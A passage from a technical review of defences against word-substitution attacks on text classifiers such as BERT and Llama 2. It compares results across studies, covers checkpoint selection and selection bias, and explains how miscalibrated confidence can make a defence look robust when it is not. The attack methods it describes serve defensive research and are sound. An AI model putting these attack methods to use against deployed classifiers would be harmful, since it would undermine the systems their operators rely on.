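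Accuracies from Wang and Lin can reasonably be compared with those from the later PuRE study, which used the same attack and the same 1,821 test sentences. Results on the 872 validation sentences belong in a separate table. For those results, a defence's gain over its own undefended baseline is more informative than its accuracy, though attack settings and training can still affect the gain.

### Sentence pairs: the evidence on QNLI

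On QNLI, the attacks in both Yang and colleagues and *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks* change only the "hypothesis". This must be the Wikipedia sentence rather than the question, because Yang and colleagues give its average length as 31 words.

Even if an attack leaves the question alone, the label can become wrong, because a poor synonym can remove the fact that answered the question. The opposite error, in which a synonym turns an irrelevant sentence into an answer, is probably much rarer, so invalid attacks are likely to be concentrated in the pairs labelled as answers.

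Yang and colleagues provide the main comparison of defences on QNLI. They attacked 800 pairs, and the table gives percentages. GBDA is the attack that has access to the model's weights and gradients.

| Defence | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 10.9 | 16.3 |
| PGD | 90.6 | 28.1 | 24.0 | 33.8 | – |
| InfoBERT | 90.4 | 23.1 | 11.1 | 12.8 | – |
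| Flooding-X | 91.8 | 27.9 | 26.2 | 29.5 | 47.8 |
| Fast, random start | 91.4 | 44.8 | 28.1 | 39.4 | – |
| Fast, start from previous pass | 91.1 | 48.3 | 33.0 | 44.3 | 42.3 |

Fast Adversarial Training leads under the first three attacks, although the figures for the older methods come from a 2022 paper, as they do on the other datasets. Starting from the previous pass added 3.5 to 4.9 points over a random start, similar to the gain on IMDB and larger than on AG News, where it made little difference.

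Under the GBDA attack on QNLI, Flooding-X beats Fast Adversarial Training by 5.5 points, slightly more than the margin of error of about 4.9. Yang and colleagues mark Flooding-X's higher figure in bold but write only that Fast Adversarial Training improved on undefended BERT by 26.0 points. Their general claim that it outperforms the other defences by a clear margin is not true here.

GBDA is also unexpectedly weak on this dataset. It leaves undefended BERT with 16.3% accuracy, compared with 0.4% on IMDB and AG News, even though an attack with access to the weights should be stronger than TextFooler. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks* also found it weak on QNLI, with success rates against BERT of 47.2% for GBDA and 80.6% for TextFooler. However, that study reports only 42.1% for GBDA on AG News, where it nearly always succeeded for Yang and colleagues, so its strength appears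 to depend heavily on the settings.

An attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so the lowest figure in each row matters most. That figure is 26.2% for Flooding-X and 33.0% for Fast Adversarial Training, both under BERT-Attack. The result under GBDA is therefore a weak reason to prefer flooding on QNLI.

Flooding's advantage over PGD under TextFooler also depends on the dataset. In the 2022 figures that Yang and colleagues reproduce, the advantage is 14.2 points on IMDB and 5.2 on AG News, but the two methods are level on QNLI. InfoBERT beats PGD by 1.1 points on IMDB but trails it by 5.0 on QNLI.

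These comparisons include no published QNLI result for the temperature method TTSO++. The closest evidence is Wang and Lin's test on SciTail, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attack with TTSO++ and with the best defence that does not use temperature.

| Dataset | No defence | TTSO++ | Best without temperature | Lead of TTSO++ (points) |
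|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6.6% | 43.3% | 15.5% (ALS) | 27.7 |
| MR | 3.9% | 38.1% | 13.6% (label smoothing) | 24.5 |
| MRPC | 2.3% | 42.5% | 11.5% (FreeLB) | 31.0 |
| SciTail | 44.5% | 54.5% | 52.2% (TAVAT) | 2.3 |

On SciTail, TTSO++'s lead over TAVAT is within sampling error, but under TextBugger it scores 49.9%, compared with 35.3% for the best defence that does not use temperature. MRPC also consists of sentence pairs, so pairing alone does not remove the advantage. These results give little basis for predicting how TTSO++ would rank on QNLI.

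### Changing the base model

Wang and Lin trained each defence on four base models: BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which have between 109 and 184 million weights, and BGE-M3, a newer model designed to produce text embeddings, which has 567 million. Flooding-X showed the clearest reversal between models. On SST-2 under the TextFooler attack, it raised BERT's accuracy from 6.6% to 11.6% but lowered RoBERTa's from 7.8% to 5.4%. Both changes are larger than sampling error on 1,821 sentences.

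A single training run could still produce such a difference, and in the later PuRE study Flooding-X did slightly worse than undefended BERT. But the pattern appears on more than one dataset. In the 2025 benchmark, flooding helped BERT in all eight combinations of dataset and attack and harmed RoBERTa in six of them.

The table gives the change in accuracy under TextFooler, in points, averaged over SST-2, MR, MRPC and SciTail to reduce the influence of individual runs.

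| Defence | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | BGE-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | +6.1 | 0.0 | −1.9 | +1.2 |
| FreeLB | +4.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| TAVAT | +5.6 | +2.1 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| Flooding-X | +4.2 | −0.5 | −1.2 | +0.2 |
| Label smoothing | +5.7 | +6.0 | +7.1 | +4.5 |
| ALS | +6.5 | +8.0 | +5.5 | +4.9 |
| TTSO++ | +30.3 | +33.1 | +36.0 | +32.1 |

PGD and TAVAT do about as well as label smoothing on BERT. On the other three models, label smoothing and ALS keep most of their gains, while the embedding-space methods and flooding add little or nothing. A comparison limited to BERT would therefore overstate how well the embedding-space methods work.

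One likely reason is that Wang and Lin used the same step size and number of steps on every base model. A shift of norm 0.20 is relatively larger in a model whose word embeddings are small and close together than in one whose embeddings are far apart. Researchers could check this by measuring the typical distance between a word and its synonyms in each model and setting the shift in proportion. The right level for flooding may also depend on how quickly a model fits its training texts.

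Other methods show the same effect. On IMDB, MixADA worked much better with BERT when it blended only the marker vector, but slightly better with RoBERTa when it blended all the vectors. The architecture can also change the ranking. On IMDB, interval bound propagation led ATFL by 12.3 points with a convolutional network but trailed it by 4.7 with an LSTM.

A stronger base model does not necessarily resist attacks better. Without a defence, DeBERTa was 3.7 points more accurate than BERT on ordinary SST-2 sentences but only 2.0 points more accurate under TextFooler. BGE-M3 is about five times as large as BERT, but both had 6.6% accuracy under attack.

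### Large language models as classifiers

Wang and Lin left large generative models out of their benchmark because the models they tried were less accurate on unaltered texts, took more computation, and gave answers that depended on the wording of the prompt, which makes results harder to reproduce. They add that most earlier work on attacks and defences used models like BERT.

The accuracy argument is weaker than it looks. Llama3-8B scored 89.5% on SST-2 with no examples in its prompt, while BERT scored 91.5% after fine-tuning on 6,920 labelled sentences. The same table lists ChatGPT-3.5 at 98% with five examples, above all three fine-tuned models. However, that figure comes from another paper, and the published ChatGPT percentages are all even whole numbers, which suggests a sample of perhaps 50 texts. On MR, Mistral-7B scored 88.9% with five examples, above BERT's 85.6%.

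An undefended large model can be somewhat harder to fool than BERT with the usual attacks. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks* used the 2023 model Llama 2-Chat 7B as a classifier by placing each text in a prompt and comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | BERT, SST-2 | Llama 2, SST-2 | BERT, QNLI | Llama 2, QNLI |
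|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 95.2 | 85.8 | 80.6 | 64.0 |
| BERT-Attack | 69.6 | 57.9 | 70.2 | 60.3 |
| TextBugger | 68.5 | 41.9 | 75.8 | 58.9 |
| BAE | 66.4 | 60.1 | 40.0 | 47.2 |
| Charmer-Fast | 100.0 | 95.5 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

Llama 2 was less vulnerable in every comparison except BAE on QNLI. The study's own attack, Charmer-Fast, nearly eliminated the difference, using about two and a half character edits per successful text. The larger model's apparent advantage therefore depends mostly on using older attacks.

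Larger fine-tuned models are not consistently more robust either. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten models to detect gender bias, political bias and hate speech. The attack success rate, averaged over the three tasks and two attacks (TextFooler and A2T), was 47% for BERT, 41% for the larger RoBERTa, and 50% and 56% for Phi-2 and Gemma 2B, which each have over two billion weights.

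Turbal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger models are more resilient, but they measure something different, the rise in attack success when a model trains first on one kind of bias and then on another. They also trained Phi-2 and Gemma with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

Defences developed on BERT may work less well on generative models. For example, PuRE's gain against TextFooler was about three times as large on BERT as on Qwen2.5.

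Adversarial training has had some success on large classifiers. *TF-Attack (2024)* reports a success rate of up to 92.5% against Baichuan, a large language model, on IMDB. Fine-tuning models on the original texts plus the attack's texts lowered the attack's success rate and barely changed clean accuracy. The attack on Baichuan changed about 11.8% of the words, with an average similarity of 0.75, so many of its texts would probably break the limits Li and colleagues set for IMDB.

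More recent attacks use a language model to write the altered text. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports success rates of 53.1% and 47.8% on two spam datasets in a black-box test. These attacks are not limited to a list of synonyms, so they would be a useful test for defences exposed only to word swaps.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) gives the most direct evidence on how model size affects adversarial training. It adversarially trained Pythia spam classifiers using GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for strings of tokens that fool the classifier. After a little of this training, larger models were harder to attack. They also needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation, because each example takes longer to process. The best model size therefore depends on whether the comparison fixes the number of examples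 or the amount of computation.

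## Which checkpoint to test

Researchers training a defence can save the model's weights after every epoch (one pass through the training data). These checkpoints differ in how well they withstand an attack, so the rule for choosing one can change the defence's result by several points.

### Four ways to choose

The table shows four checkpoints from an invented training run of ten epochs, in percent.

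| Epoch | Clean accuracy, validation texts | Accuracy under attack, validation texts | Accuracy under attack, test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.8 | 24 | 25 |
| 4 | 92.5 | 31 | 29 |
| 7 | 92.3 | 30 | 32 |
| 10 | 92.1 | 27 | 26 |

Testing the last epoch gives 26% for this defence. Choosing the checkpoint by clean validation accuracy gives 25%, by validation accuracy under attack 29%, and by the best test result 32%.

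Testing the checkpoint from the last epoch needs no extra measurements and prevents researchers from picking a lucky result. But it favours defences still improving when training stops, so the outcome depends on how many epochs the researchers chose. In *Flooding-X*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained every model for ten epochs and tested the checkpoint from the last epoch.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest clean validation accuracy takes little computation, but clean accuracy doesn't directly measure robustness. When several checkpoints have nearly the same clean accuracy, this rule may choose a fragile one because it classified a few more clean texts correctly. Wang and Lin used a version of this rule, training for four epochs at each of three learning rates and keeping the model with the highest validation accuracy.

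Choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy under attack selects for robustness, which is what the comparison measures. But it requires attacking every candidate checkpoint, and it favours models that resist the particular attack used. Choosing by test accuracy under attack has the same bias, and it also overstates the defence's accuracy because the highest score is partly luck.

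### Early stopping in image recognition

Research on image classifiers first made it clear that this choice matters. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks with PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2% soon after epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the error on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting.

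At the time, researchers regarded a newer method, TRADES, as a substantial improvement on PGD. Its published error under attack was 43.4%, but that figure came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. With the same network and attack as in the TRADES paper, PGD's best checkpoint had an error of 42.3%, 1.1 points lower than the published TRADES result. Comparing the early TRADES checkpoint with a fully trained PGD model would have given TRADES an advantage of about 8 points, nearly all of it due to the choice of checkpoint.

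They chose these best checkpoints using the test images, so they also tried a fairer rule. With a smaller network, they held out 1,000 training images and picked the checkpoint with the lowest error on them. Its test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test images, so using validation data kept almost all of the benefit.

No other remedy did better on its own. Networks trained to the end had an error of 55.2% with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and 49.1% with mixup, which blends pairs of training images.

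These numbers do not transfer directly to text. The image networks trained for well over a hundred epochs, while BERT starts from pre-trained weights and usually needs fewer than ten.

### Robust overfitting in BERT

Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for the same effect in BERT on SST-2. They trained it with FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT for 100 epochs and measured the loss under a ten-step PGD attack on the word embeddings. The loss under attack approached zero on the training texts within a few epochs, but on the test texts it rose from the first epochs onward.

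Zhu and Rao attacked the training texts again from new random starting points to find out whether the models had memorised them. Models trained with FreeLB and TAVAT still classified nearly all of the texts correctly, but the loss rose sharply when the attack took more than the ten steps used in training. They conclude that the models had memorised the shifted training texts and learned little that carried over to new texts or larger shifts.

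The loss can rise without the model misclassifying more texts. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 attacked texts right, with an average loss of 0.1 on those 80, and gives the correct label of each of the other 20 a probability of 30%. The loss on each of those 20 is −ln 0.3 = 1.2, so the average over all 100 is 0.32. If further training makes the model more confident in both its correct and its wrong predictions, the loss on the 80 might fall to 0.02 and the probability of the correct label for the other 20 to 2%. The overall average loss would then rise to 0.80, but accuracy would still be 80%.

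Selecting a checkpoint by loss can give a different model from selecting by accuracy. Raising the dropout rate from 10% to 40% lowered the test loss under attack but also lowered accuracy. Rates of 70% to 90% made the loss fall as training went on, but accuracy stayed low. None of the seven weight decay strengths tried stopped the loss from rising, and the largest ones reduced accuracy.

Flooding, which keeps the training loss near a chosen level, worked much better against PGD. With the level set to 0.1, the test loss of all three methods stayed low for 100 epochs, and accuracy under PGD improved. FreeLB had its lowest test loss at a level of 0.2. Flooding had a similar benefit for DeBERTa models trained on AG News for ten epochs.

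### Why PGD is a poor guide to TextFooler

The same study then attacked the models with TextFooler. The table gives accuracy under that attack.

| Training | BERT on SST-2 | With flooding | DeBERTa on AG News | With flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 7.0% | – | 12.6% | – |
| FreeLB | 8.9% | 11.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% |
| TAVAT | 14.6% | 11.2% | 25.6% | 21.1% |
| InfoBERT | 6.3% | 6.8% | 27.5% | 29.5% |

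Flooding raised FreeLB's accuracy on SST-2 by 3.0 points but lowered TAVAT's by 3.3. Both changes are only just larger than the sampling error for 872 sentences, and each model comes from a single training run. The result for TAVAT is more convincing because its accuracy also fell on AG News, by 4.5 points. InfoBERT's gain on SST-2 amounts to four more sentences classified correctly.

Zhu and Rao don't explain the fall for TAVAT, but their settings may explain why PGD and TextFooler can give different results. Ten steps of 0.01 from a random start of up to 0.02 can shift a text's embeddings by at most 0.12, less than the 0.20 that TextDefender's defaults allow. If the PGD test used the same settings, it checked only points very close to each text, and replacing a word can move its embedding much further. TextFooler is also a much stronger attack. The plots show FreeLB's accuracy at roughly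 80% under PGD, compared with 8.9% under TextFooler.

Most texts that survive PGD therefore still fail under TextFooler. A PGD check is an attractive way to choose a checkpoint because it takes only ten gradient steps per text, but here it would have led to adding flooding to TAVAT.

The study also does not show whether robust overfitting lowers accuracy under TextFooler. It held out 10% of the training set for validation, but it does not report which epoch's models it attacked with TextFooler or how their accuracy changed during training.

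### The dispute over flooding

Researchers disagree about whether flooding protects a classifier without adversarial training. Liu and colleagues reported large gains, and Yang and colleagues copied from that paper the older results they compared with Fast Adversarial Training. On SST-2, ordinary flooding raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 10.8% to 26.4%, and Liu and colleagues' version, Flooding-X, raised it to 34.9%. Flooding-X gained 16 to 23 points on the other three datasets. An epoch on SST-2 took 272 seconds with flooding, compared with 260 for ordinary fine-tuning and 1,305 for PGD.

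Their theoretical argument starts from what happens near the flood level, where training alternates between lowering and raising the loss. If θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient of the loss and ε for the learning rate, one step down followed by one step up gives approximately

θ − (ε²/2) ∇‖g(θ)‖²

The two steps almost cancel, and what remains slowly reduces the size of the gradient. The weights drift towards a flat region, where small changes to them hardly affect the loss. This explains flooding reasonably well, but an attacker changes the text, not the weights, and the loss may still be sensitive to changes in the text. To support a link between the two kinds of flatness, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings and found that the loss changed least for Flooding-X, but random noise is much weaker than a search for harmful words.

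Flooding-X differs from ordinary flooding in how it finds the level. If a training step follows the gradient g₁ of one example, the loss on another example with gradient g₂ changes by about

ΔL₂ ≈ −ε g₁ · g₂

A positive product means the step helps both examples, and a negative one means it helps the first but hurts the second. Flooding-X averages the cosine of the angle between such gradients over pairs of batches and different labels. When this average changes sign, the model is supposedly about to overfit, and the training loss at that point becomes the flood level. The paper describes the change as positive to negative in one place and negative to positive in another, which makes the method harder to reproduce.

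Later studies did not find gains of this size. The table compares accuracy under TextFooler for BERT on SST-2.

| Study | Training texts | Epochs | No defence | Flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | about 67,000 | 10 | 10.8% | 34.9% |
| Zhu and Rao | about 61,000 | not stated | 7.0% | 4.1% to 7.5% |
| Wang and Lin | 6,920 | 4 | 6.6% | 11.6% |

Zhu and Rao tried ordinary flooding at three levels taken from the original paper and concluded that it does little without adversarial training. Wang and Lin cited them in support and wrote that Flooding-X consistently underperforms, although their table shows a gain of 5 points for BERT. Flooding-X lowered DeBERTa's accuracy from 8.6% to 7.4%. The later PuRE study found that BERT was slightly less accurate with Flooding-X than without it.

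The number of epochs could explain the small gain in the 2025 benchmark. Liu and colleagues attacked their SST-2 models during training and found that Flooding-X at epoch 5 was about as robust as ordinary BERT at the last epoch. If that run matches their main results, Flooding-X's accuracy was then around 11%, close to the 11.6% that Wang and Lin measured after four epochs. It rose steeply from epoch 7. Liu and colleagues explain that flooding has no effect until the training loss falls below the flood level, which was happening in most batches by then.

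The smaller dataset makes the difference in training even larger. Ten epochs on 67,349 texts amount to 673,490 training examples, about 24 times as many as the 27,680 from four epochs on 6,920 texts.

However, nobody has shown that checkpoint choice caused the failed replications. The studies also differ in training data, software and probably flood level, and Liu and colleagues report that a slight change in the level can greatly alter robustness. Early stopping is a weaker explanation for the 2023 result, because several of that study's other flooding experiments ran for ten epochs or more. A direct test would be to train models with flooding on the larger SST-2 release for ten epochs, at several flood levels and with several random seeds, and attack every checkpoint. The original gain should count as unconfirmed until someone does this.

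### When longer training helps

Like Flooding-X, Fast Adversarial Training improved late in training. It needed about 30 epochs to reach its full robustness, so stopping it after the usual three would have missed part of the gain.

The methods that Zhu and Rao examined also gave clear gains when Zhu, Gu and colleagues trained every model for ten epochs. The two studies have the same first author and tested on the same 872 SST-2 sentences. Under TextFooler, accuracy was 32.8% without a defence, 40.4% with TAVAT, 41.7% with InfoBERT and 42.7% with FreeLB. The attack could change only 15% of the words and had to keep a similarity of 0.84. These limits probably explain why the undefended model did so much better than the 7.0% in the other study. The results do not show which epoch was best, but rising loss under PGD evidently does not rule out a useful gain under a word attack with these limits.

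The best stopping point therefore differs between defences, and one fixed number of epochs can favour some of them.

### Early-bird tickets

Some of what makes a model robust may nevertheless form very early in training. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (Xi, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) uses this to shorten training. A "ticket" is a smaller network inside the full one that can learn the task when trained separately. Its method, EarlyRobust, finds a ticket in BERT as follows.

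1. Attach an adjustable importance number to every attention head, a part of a layer that mixes information between words, and to every intermediate neuron. Train these numbers and the weights on shifted embeddings, with a penalty that pushes unneeded importance numbers towards zero.
2. Every 0.05 epochs, list the parts that pruning would remove. Stop once this list has barely changed five times in a row.
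3. Remove the least important parts, return the remaining weights to their pre-trained values, and fine-tune the smaller network on ordinary texts.

The list usually settled after 0.15 to 0.3 epochs. The table gives accuracy under the TextFooler attack and, for IMDB, training speed as a multiple of PGD's.

| Training | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.8% | 17.9% | 28.6% | 9.4 |
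| EarlyBERT | 3.4% | 13.4% | 32.8% | 15.6 |
| PGD | 30.2% | 18.1% | 36.8% | 1.0 |
| FreeLB | 35.0% | 29.4% | 34.8% | 1.2 |
| EarlyRobust | 63.8% | 28.8% | 41.0% | 12.6 |

EarlyBERT prunes the network in a similar way to EarlyRobust but searches without adversarial training. EarlyBERT's poor results on IMDB and SST-2 suggest that EarlyRobust's brief adversarial search matters more than its smaller size. EarlyRobust beat PGD by 33.6 points on IMDB. Its 4.2-point lead on AG News could be chance if the study attacked 500 texts, as its rounded figures suggest. Under TextBugger, EarlyRobust trailed PGD on AG News by 6.4 points.

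EarlyRobust uses the first fraction of an epoch only to choose which parts of the model to keep. It discards the weights from that stage and attacks a fully fine-tuned model, so its results are not evidence for testing an early checkpoint.

### How much choosing the best result inflates it

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy under attack of 40%, and researchers attack each one on its own random sample of 1,000 texts. Each result has a standard error of 1.55 points. The highest of ten independent results from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the study would report

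40 + 1.54 × 1.55 = 42.4%

The extra 2.4 points come entirely from choosing the luckiest result.

Researchers usually attack the same texts at every checkpoint, which makes the results move together. If the sample happens to contain many easy texts, all ten figures rise, and this shared luck does not help any checkpoint win. For checkpoints that are equally good, the average inflation is then about

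c × √(d / 2n)

where n is the number of texts, d is the share of texts on which two checkpoints have different outcomes, and c depends on the number of checkpoints. For independent results at 40% accuracy, d is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, which gives the 1.55 points above. If two checkpoints differ on only 16% of the texts, the square root is 0.89 points.

| Checkpoints | c | Inflation, independent results (points) | Inflation, same texts, d = 0.16 (points) |
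|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

With 100 texts, the standard error is 4.9 points, and the best of ten independent results is inflated by 7.5 points. The inflation is smaller when one checkpoint is truly much better than the others, because it would usually score highest even without luck.

If every defence in a comparison gets the same number of attempts, much of the inflation cancels out. The problem is greatest when researchers report the best of many checkpoints for their own method and a single checkpoint, or a copied figure, for the others.

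Searching over settings has the same effect. Liu and colleagues tried flood levels for ordinary flooding in steps of 0.01 and reported the best result for each dataset. If they chose by test accuracy among twenty equally good levels, sampling error on 1,821 sentences would add about 2 points. Each level also needs a new training run, and if runs differ with a standard deviation of 4 points, the total rises to nearly 8 points. That is about half of the 15.6-point gain they reported for ordinary flooding on SST-2, so choosing a lucky level is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

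### A procedure for choosing

The following procedure gives each defence a fair chance to reach its best epoch without using the test set to find it.

1. Before training, fix the maximum number of epochs, the checkpoints to save and the selection rule. Use them for every defence and for the undefended model. Ten epochs is a reasonable start, with more if accuracy under attack is still rising at the end.
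2. Hold out part of the training set for validation. This is especially important for the GLUE versions of SST-2 and QNLI, where the public validation texts usually serve as the test set.
3. Drop any checkpoint whose clean validation accuracy is more than, say, 1 point below that of the best one. Set this tolerance in advance.
4. Attack the remaining checkpoints on the same few hundred validation texts, with the attack and limits planned for the final test. Keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under attack, and in a tie take the earlier one.
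5. Attack the test texts with that checkpoint only, and include at least one attack that played no part in the choice. Also report the last epoch's result, so that readers can see how much the selection mattered.
6. Repeat all of this with at least three random seeds, and report the average and the spread.

Step 4 is practical on short texts. TextFooler needed about 150 queries per SST-2 sentence against Flooding-X, so attacking 500 sentences at ten checkpoints takes 750,000 runs of the classifier, probably less computation than ten epochs of training on the larger SST-2 release. IMDB reviews needed 2,315 queries each, so the same test would take 11.6 million runs. Attacking 200 reviews at three widely spaced checkpoints reduces this to 1.4 million. The choice of checkpoint is then less precise and may miss the best epoch, but the test result is still free of selection bias.

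## Checking that a gain does not come from distorted confidence

A defence can score well under attack even if its classifier is no harder to fool. Most attacks use the classifier's probabilities to choose which words to change, and the search fails if those probabilities hardly change when a word is swapped. The adversarial examples still exist, and a better search would find them. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) call this an illusion of robustness and give a way to test for it.

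### Why the search stalls

With two labels, the probability of the correct label depends only on the score margin m, which is its score minus the score of the other label, and on the temperature T:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

Suppose a word swap lowers the margin from 2 to 1.5. At a temperature of 1, the probability drops from 0.88 to 0.82, and the attack keeps the swap. At a temperature of 0.05, the margin is effectively 40 before the swap and 30 after, and both probabilities round to 1. In the 32-bit arithmetic that classifiers normally use, any margin above about 0.9 gives a probability of exactly 1 at this temperature.

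This disables both stages of TextFooler. Deleting a word no longer changes the probability, so most words get the same importance score and are ranked arbitrarily. When the attack then tries synonyms, none appears to help. Li and colleagues point out that an attack of this kind skips a word if no replacement lowers the score. In this example, five swaps that each reduce the margin by 0.5 would flip the label, but the search never keeps the first one. The attack can still succeed when a single swap is enough to flip the label.

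Raina and colleagues checked the first stage by ranking the words of each text by importance twice, once with an ordinary classifier and once with a highly overconfident version of it. Both versions predict the same label for every text, but their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS.

A very high temperature pushes the probabilities towards an even split. At a temperature of one million, margins of 2 and 1.5 give probabilities of 0.5000005 and 0.5000004. The better swap still has the lower probability, but rounding soon hides the difference.

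### A large gain from an unchanged classifier

Raina and colleagues showed how much this matters by dividing an undefended DeBERTa's scores by a small temperature before converting them to probabilities. On Rotten Tomatoes, the set of film-review sentences that other studies call MR, this raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%. Clean accuracy stayed at 89.0% because the division doesn't change any predicted label.

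Accuracy rose from 20.4% to 59.3% under PWWS and from 20.1% to 65.6% under DeepWordBug, but only from 31.4% to 37.7% under BAE. BAE has a strict similarity threshold, so its successful attacks probably need few swaps and depend less on small changes in probability.

Dividing by a very large temperature did much less on this dataset, raising accuracy under TextFooler to 21.0%. On AG News, both distortions greatly raised the undefended model's accuracy, from 31.6% to 59.2% with a large temperature and to 84.8% with a small one.

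### How training can cause the same distortion

Some training procedures accidentally have the same effect as dividing by 0.05. Raina and colleagues found this in DDi-AT, a method from image recognition that combines the gradients from several adversarial shifts into one update of the weights. On Rotten Tomatoes, their DDi-AT model gave its predicted label an average probability of 99.97%, compared with 97.1% for ordinary training. On texts altered by PWWS, the averages were 99.9% and 86.0%.

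The cause was gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradient for the weights to the same length at every update. (PGD and FreeLB also normalise a gradient, but only to set the direction of the embedding shift.) Normally, the gradient shrinks as the classifier gets its training texts right, so the updates become smaller. With normalisation, a tiny gradient changes the weights as much as a large one, which probably keeps driving the scores apart long after the predicted labels are correct.

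A comparison with gradient clipping supports this explanation. Clipping shortens gradients above a set length but never lengthens small ones. Without adversarial training, average confidence was 97.0% with clipping and 99.96% with normalisation. Normalisation alone raised accuracy under TextFooler attacks from 17.8% to 47.2%.

### Recalibrating before the attack

Recalibration chooses a new temperature that brings the probabilities back into a useful range. The procedure has four steps.

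1. Run the classifier on labelled validation texts and record its raw scores.
2. Find the temperature T that minimises the average of −ln p(correct label), where p is calculated from the scores divided by T.
3. Divide the classifier's scores by this temperature and run the attack on the result.
4. Give the altered texts to the original classifier and count how many it still labels correctly.

In the earlier example, the overconfident classifier has a margin of 2/0.05 = 40. If it is wrong about a validation text by that margin, the loss on that text is 40, so even a few such mistakes make a higher temperature preferable. A temperature of 20 restores the margin of 2, which the attack can again distinguish from a margin of 1.5.

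Step 2 can fail on an underconfident classifier. In one test, recalibration left the classifier's average confidence unchanged at 50.0000%. Raina and colleagues suggest that gradient descent works poorly here because the right temperature must lie in the narrow range between 0 and 1.

Their alternative is to search directly for the temperature at which an attack does the most damage. They ran DeepWordBug on the validation texts at up to about ten temperatures, using a standard method for finding a curve's lowest point. This is slower because every temperature needs a new attack, but it works in both directions.

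Other ways to recalibrate are riskier than fitting a single temperature. Under TextFooler, DDi-AT had an accuracy of 38.8% with Platt scaling, which fits more than one number, compared with 18.4% with a single temperature. The Platt scaling result also varied by 32 points between training runs. A single temperature preserves the order of the labels, so a text that fools the recalibrated classifier also fools the original.

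### What remained of each gain

The table gives DeBERTa's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes under TextFooler, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| No defence, scores divided by a small temperature | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| No defence, scores divided by a large temperature | 21.0% | 21.9% (17.8% with direct search) |
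| Ordinary training with gradient normalisation | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| DDi-AT | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| PGD with gradient normalisation | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| PGD | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| FreeLB | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Augmentation with DeepWordBug's texts | 22.4% | 22.4% |

Recalibration almost eliminates the gains of 29 to 40 points from overconfidence, but it does not reduce the small gains in the last three rows. PGD and FreeLB used the same library defaults here as in the benchmark by Wang and Lin, so their modest gains in that benchmark probably do not come from distorted confidence either.

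Distorted confidence can also hide a real improvement. With three search steps per adversarial shift, DDi-AT scored 61.1% under PWWS before recalibration and 23.1% after it. With seven steps, it scored 40.1% before and 31.2% after. Anyone choosing the number of steps from the results before recalibration would have picked the less robust model. Under DeepWordBug, the seven-step result varied by almost 16 points between runs before recalibration, but by only 0.6 points after it.

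The evidence on AG News is less complete because Raina and colleagues give no recalibrated figure for DDi-AT. The model reached 88.1% accuracy under TextFooler and 94.3% on clean text, so the attack succeeded on less than 7% of the texts it had classified correctly, but its true robustness is unknown. The undefended model with a small temperature doesn't need a recalibration test, because undoing the division by the temperature restores the original classifier, which has 31.6% accuracy under attack.

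After recalibration, an AG News model trained with gradient normalisation and no other defence scored 29.5%, slightly below ordinary training. The PGD and FreeLB models in the same study scored 45.9% and 44.1% on AG News, but without recalibration. Both methods passed the check on Rotten Tomatoes when trained without gradient normalisation, but this doesn't establish that they would pass it on AG News.

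### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also propose using temperature as a real defence. During training, they divide the scores by a large number, such as 200, before computing the loss. The classifier then has to produce much larger score margins to reach the same probability. For two labels and a probability of 95%, the margin must be

m = T × ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 T

which is 2.9 at a temperature of 1, 29 at 10 and 589 at 200. Their hope is that a larger margin makes the label harder to flip.

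Multiplying every score by 200 would also give a margin of 589 without removing any adversarial examples, so the method helps only if training does more to the classifier than scale up its scores. Large margins can also create an illusion of robustness because, without the division at test time, a margin of 29 already gives a probability that rounds to 1.

About a fifth of DeBERTa's apparent gain from training at a temperature of 200 remained after recalibration. The model scored 56.6% under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes before recalibration and 26.8% after it, compared with 18.8% for a recalibrated model trained at a temperature of 1.

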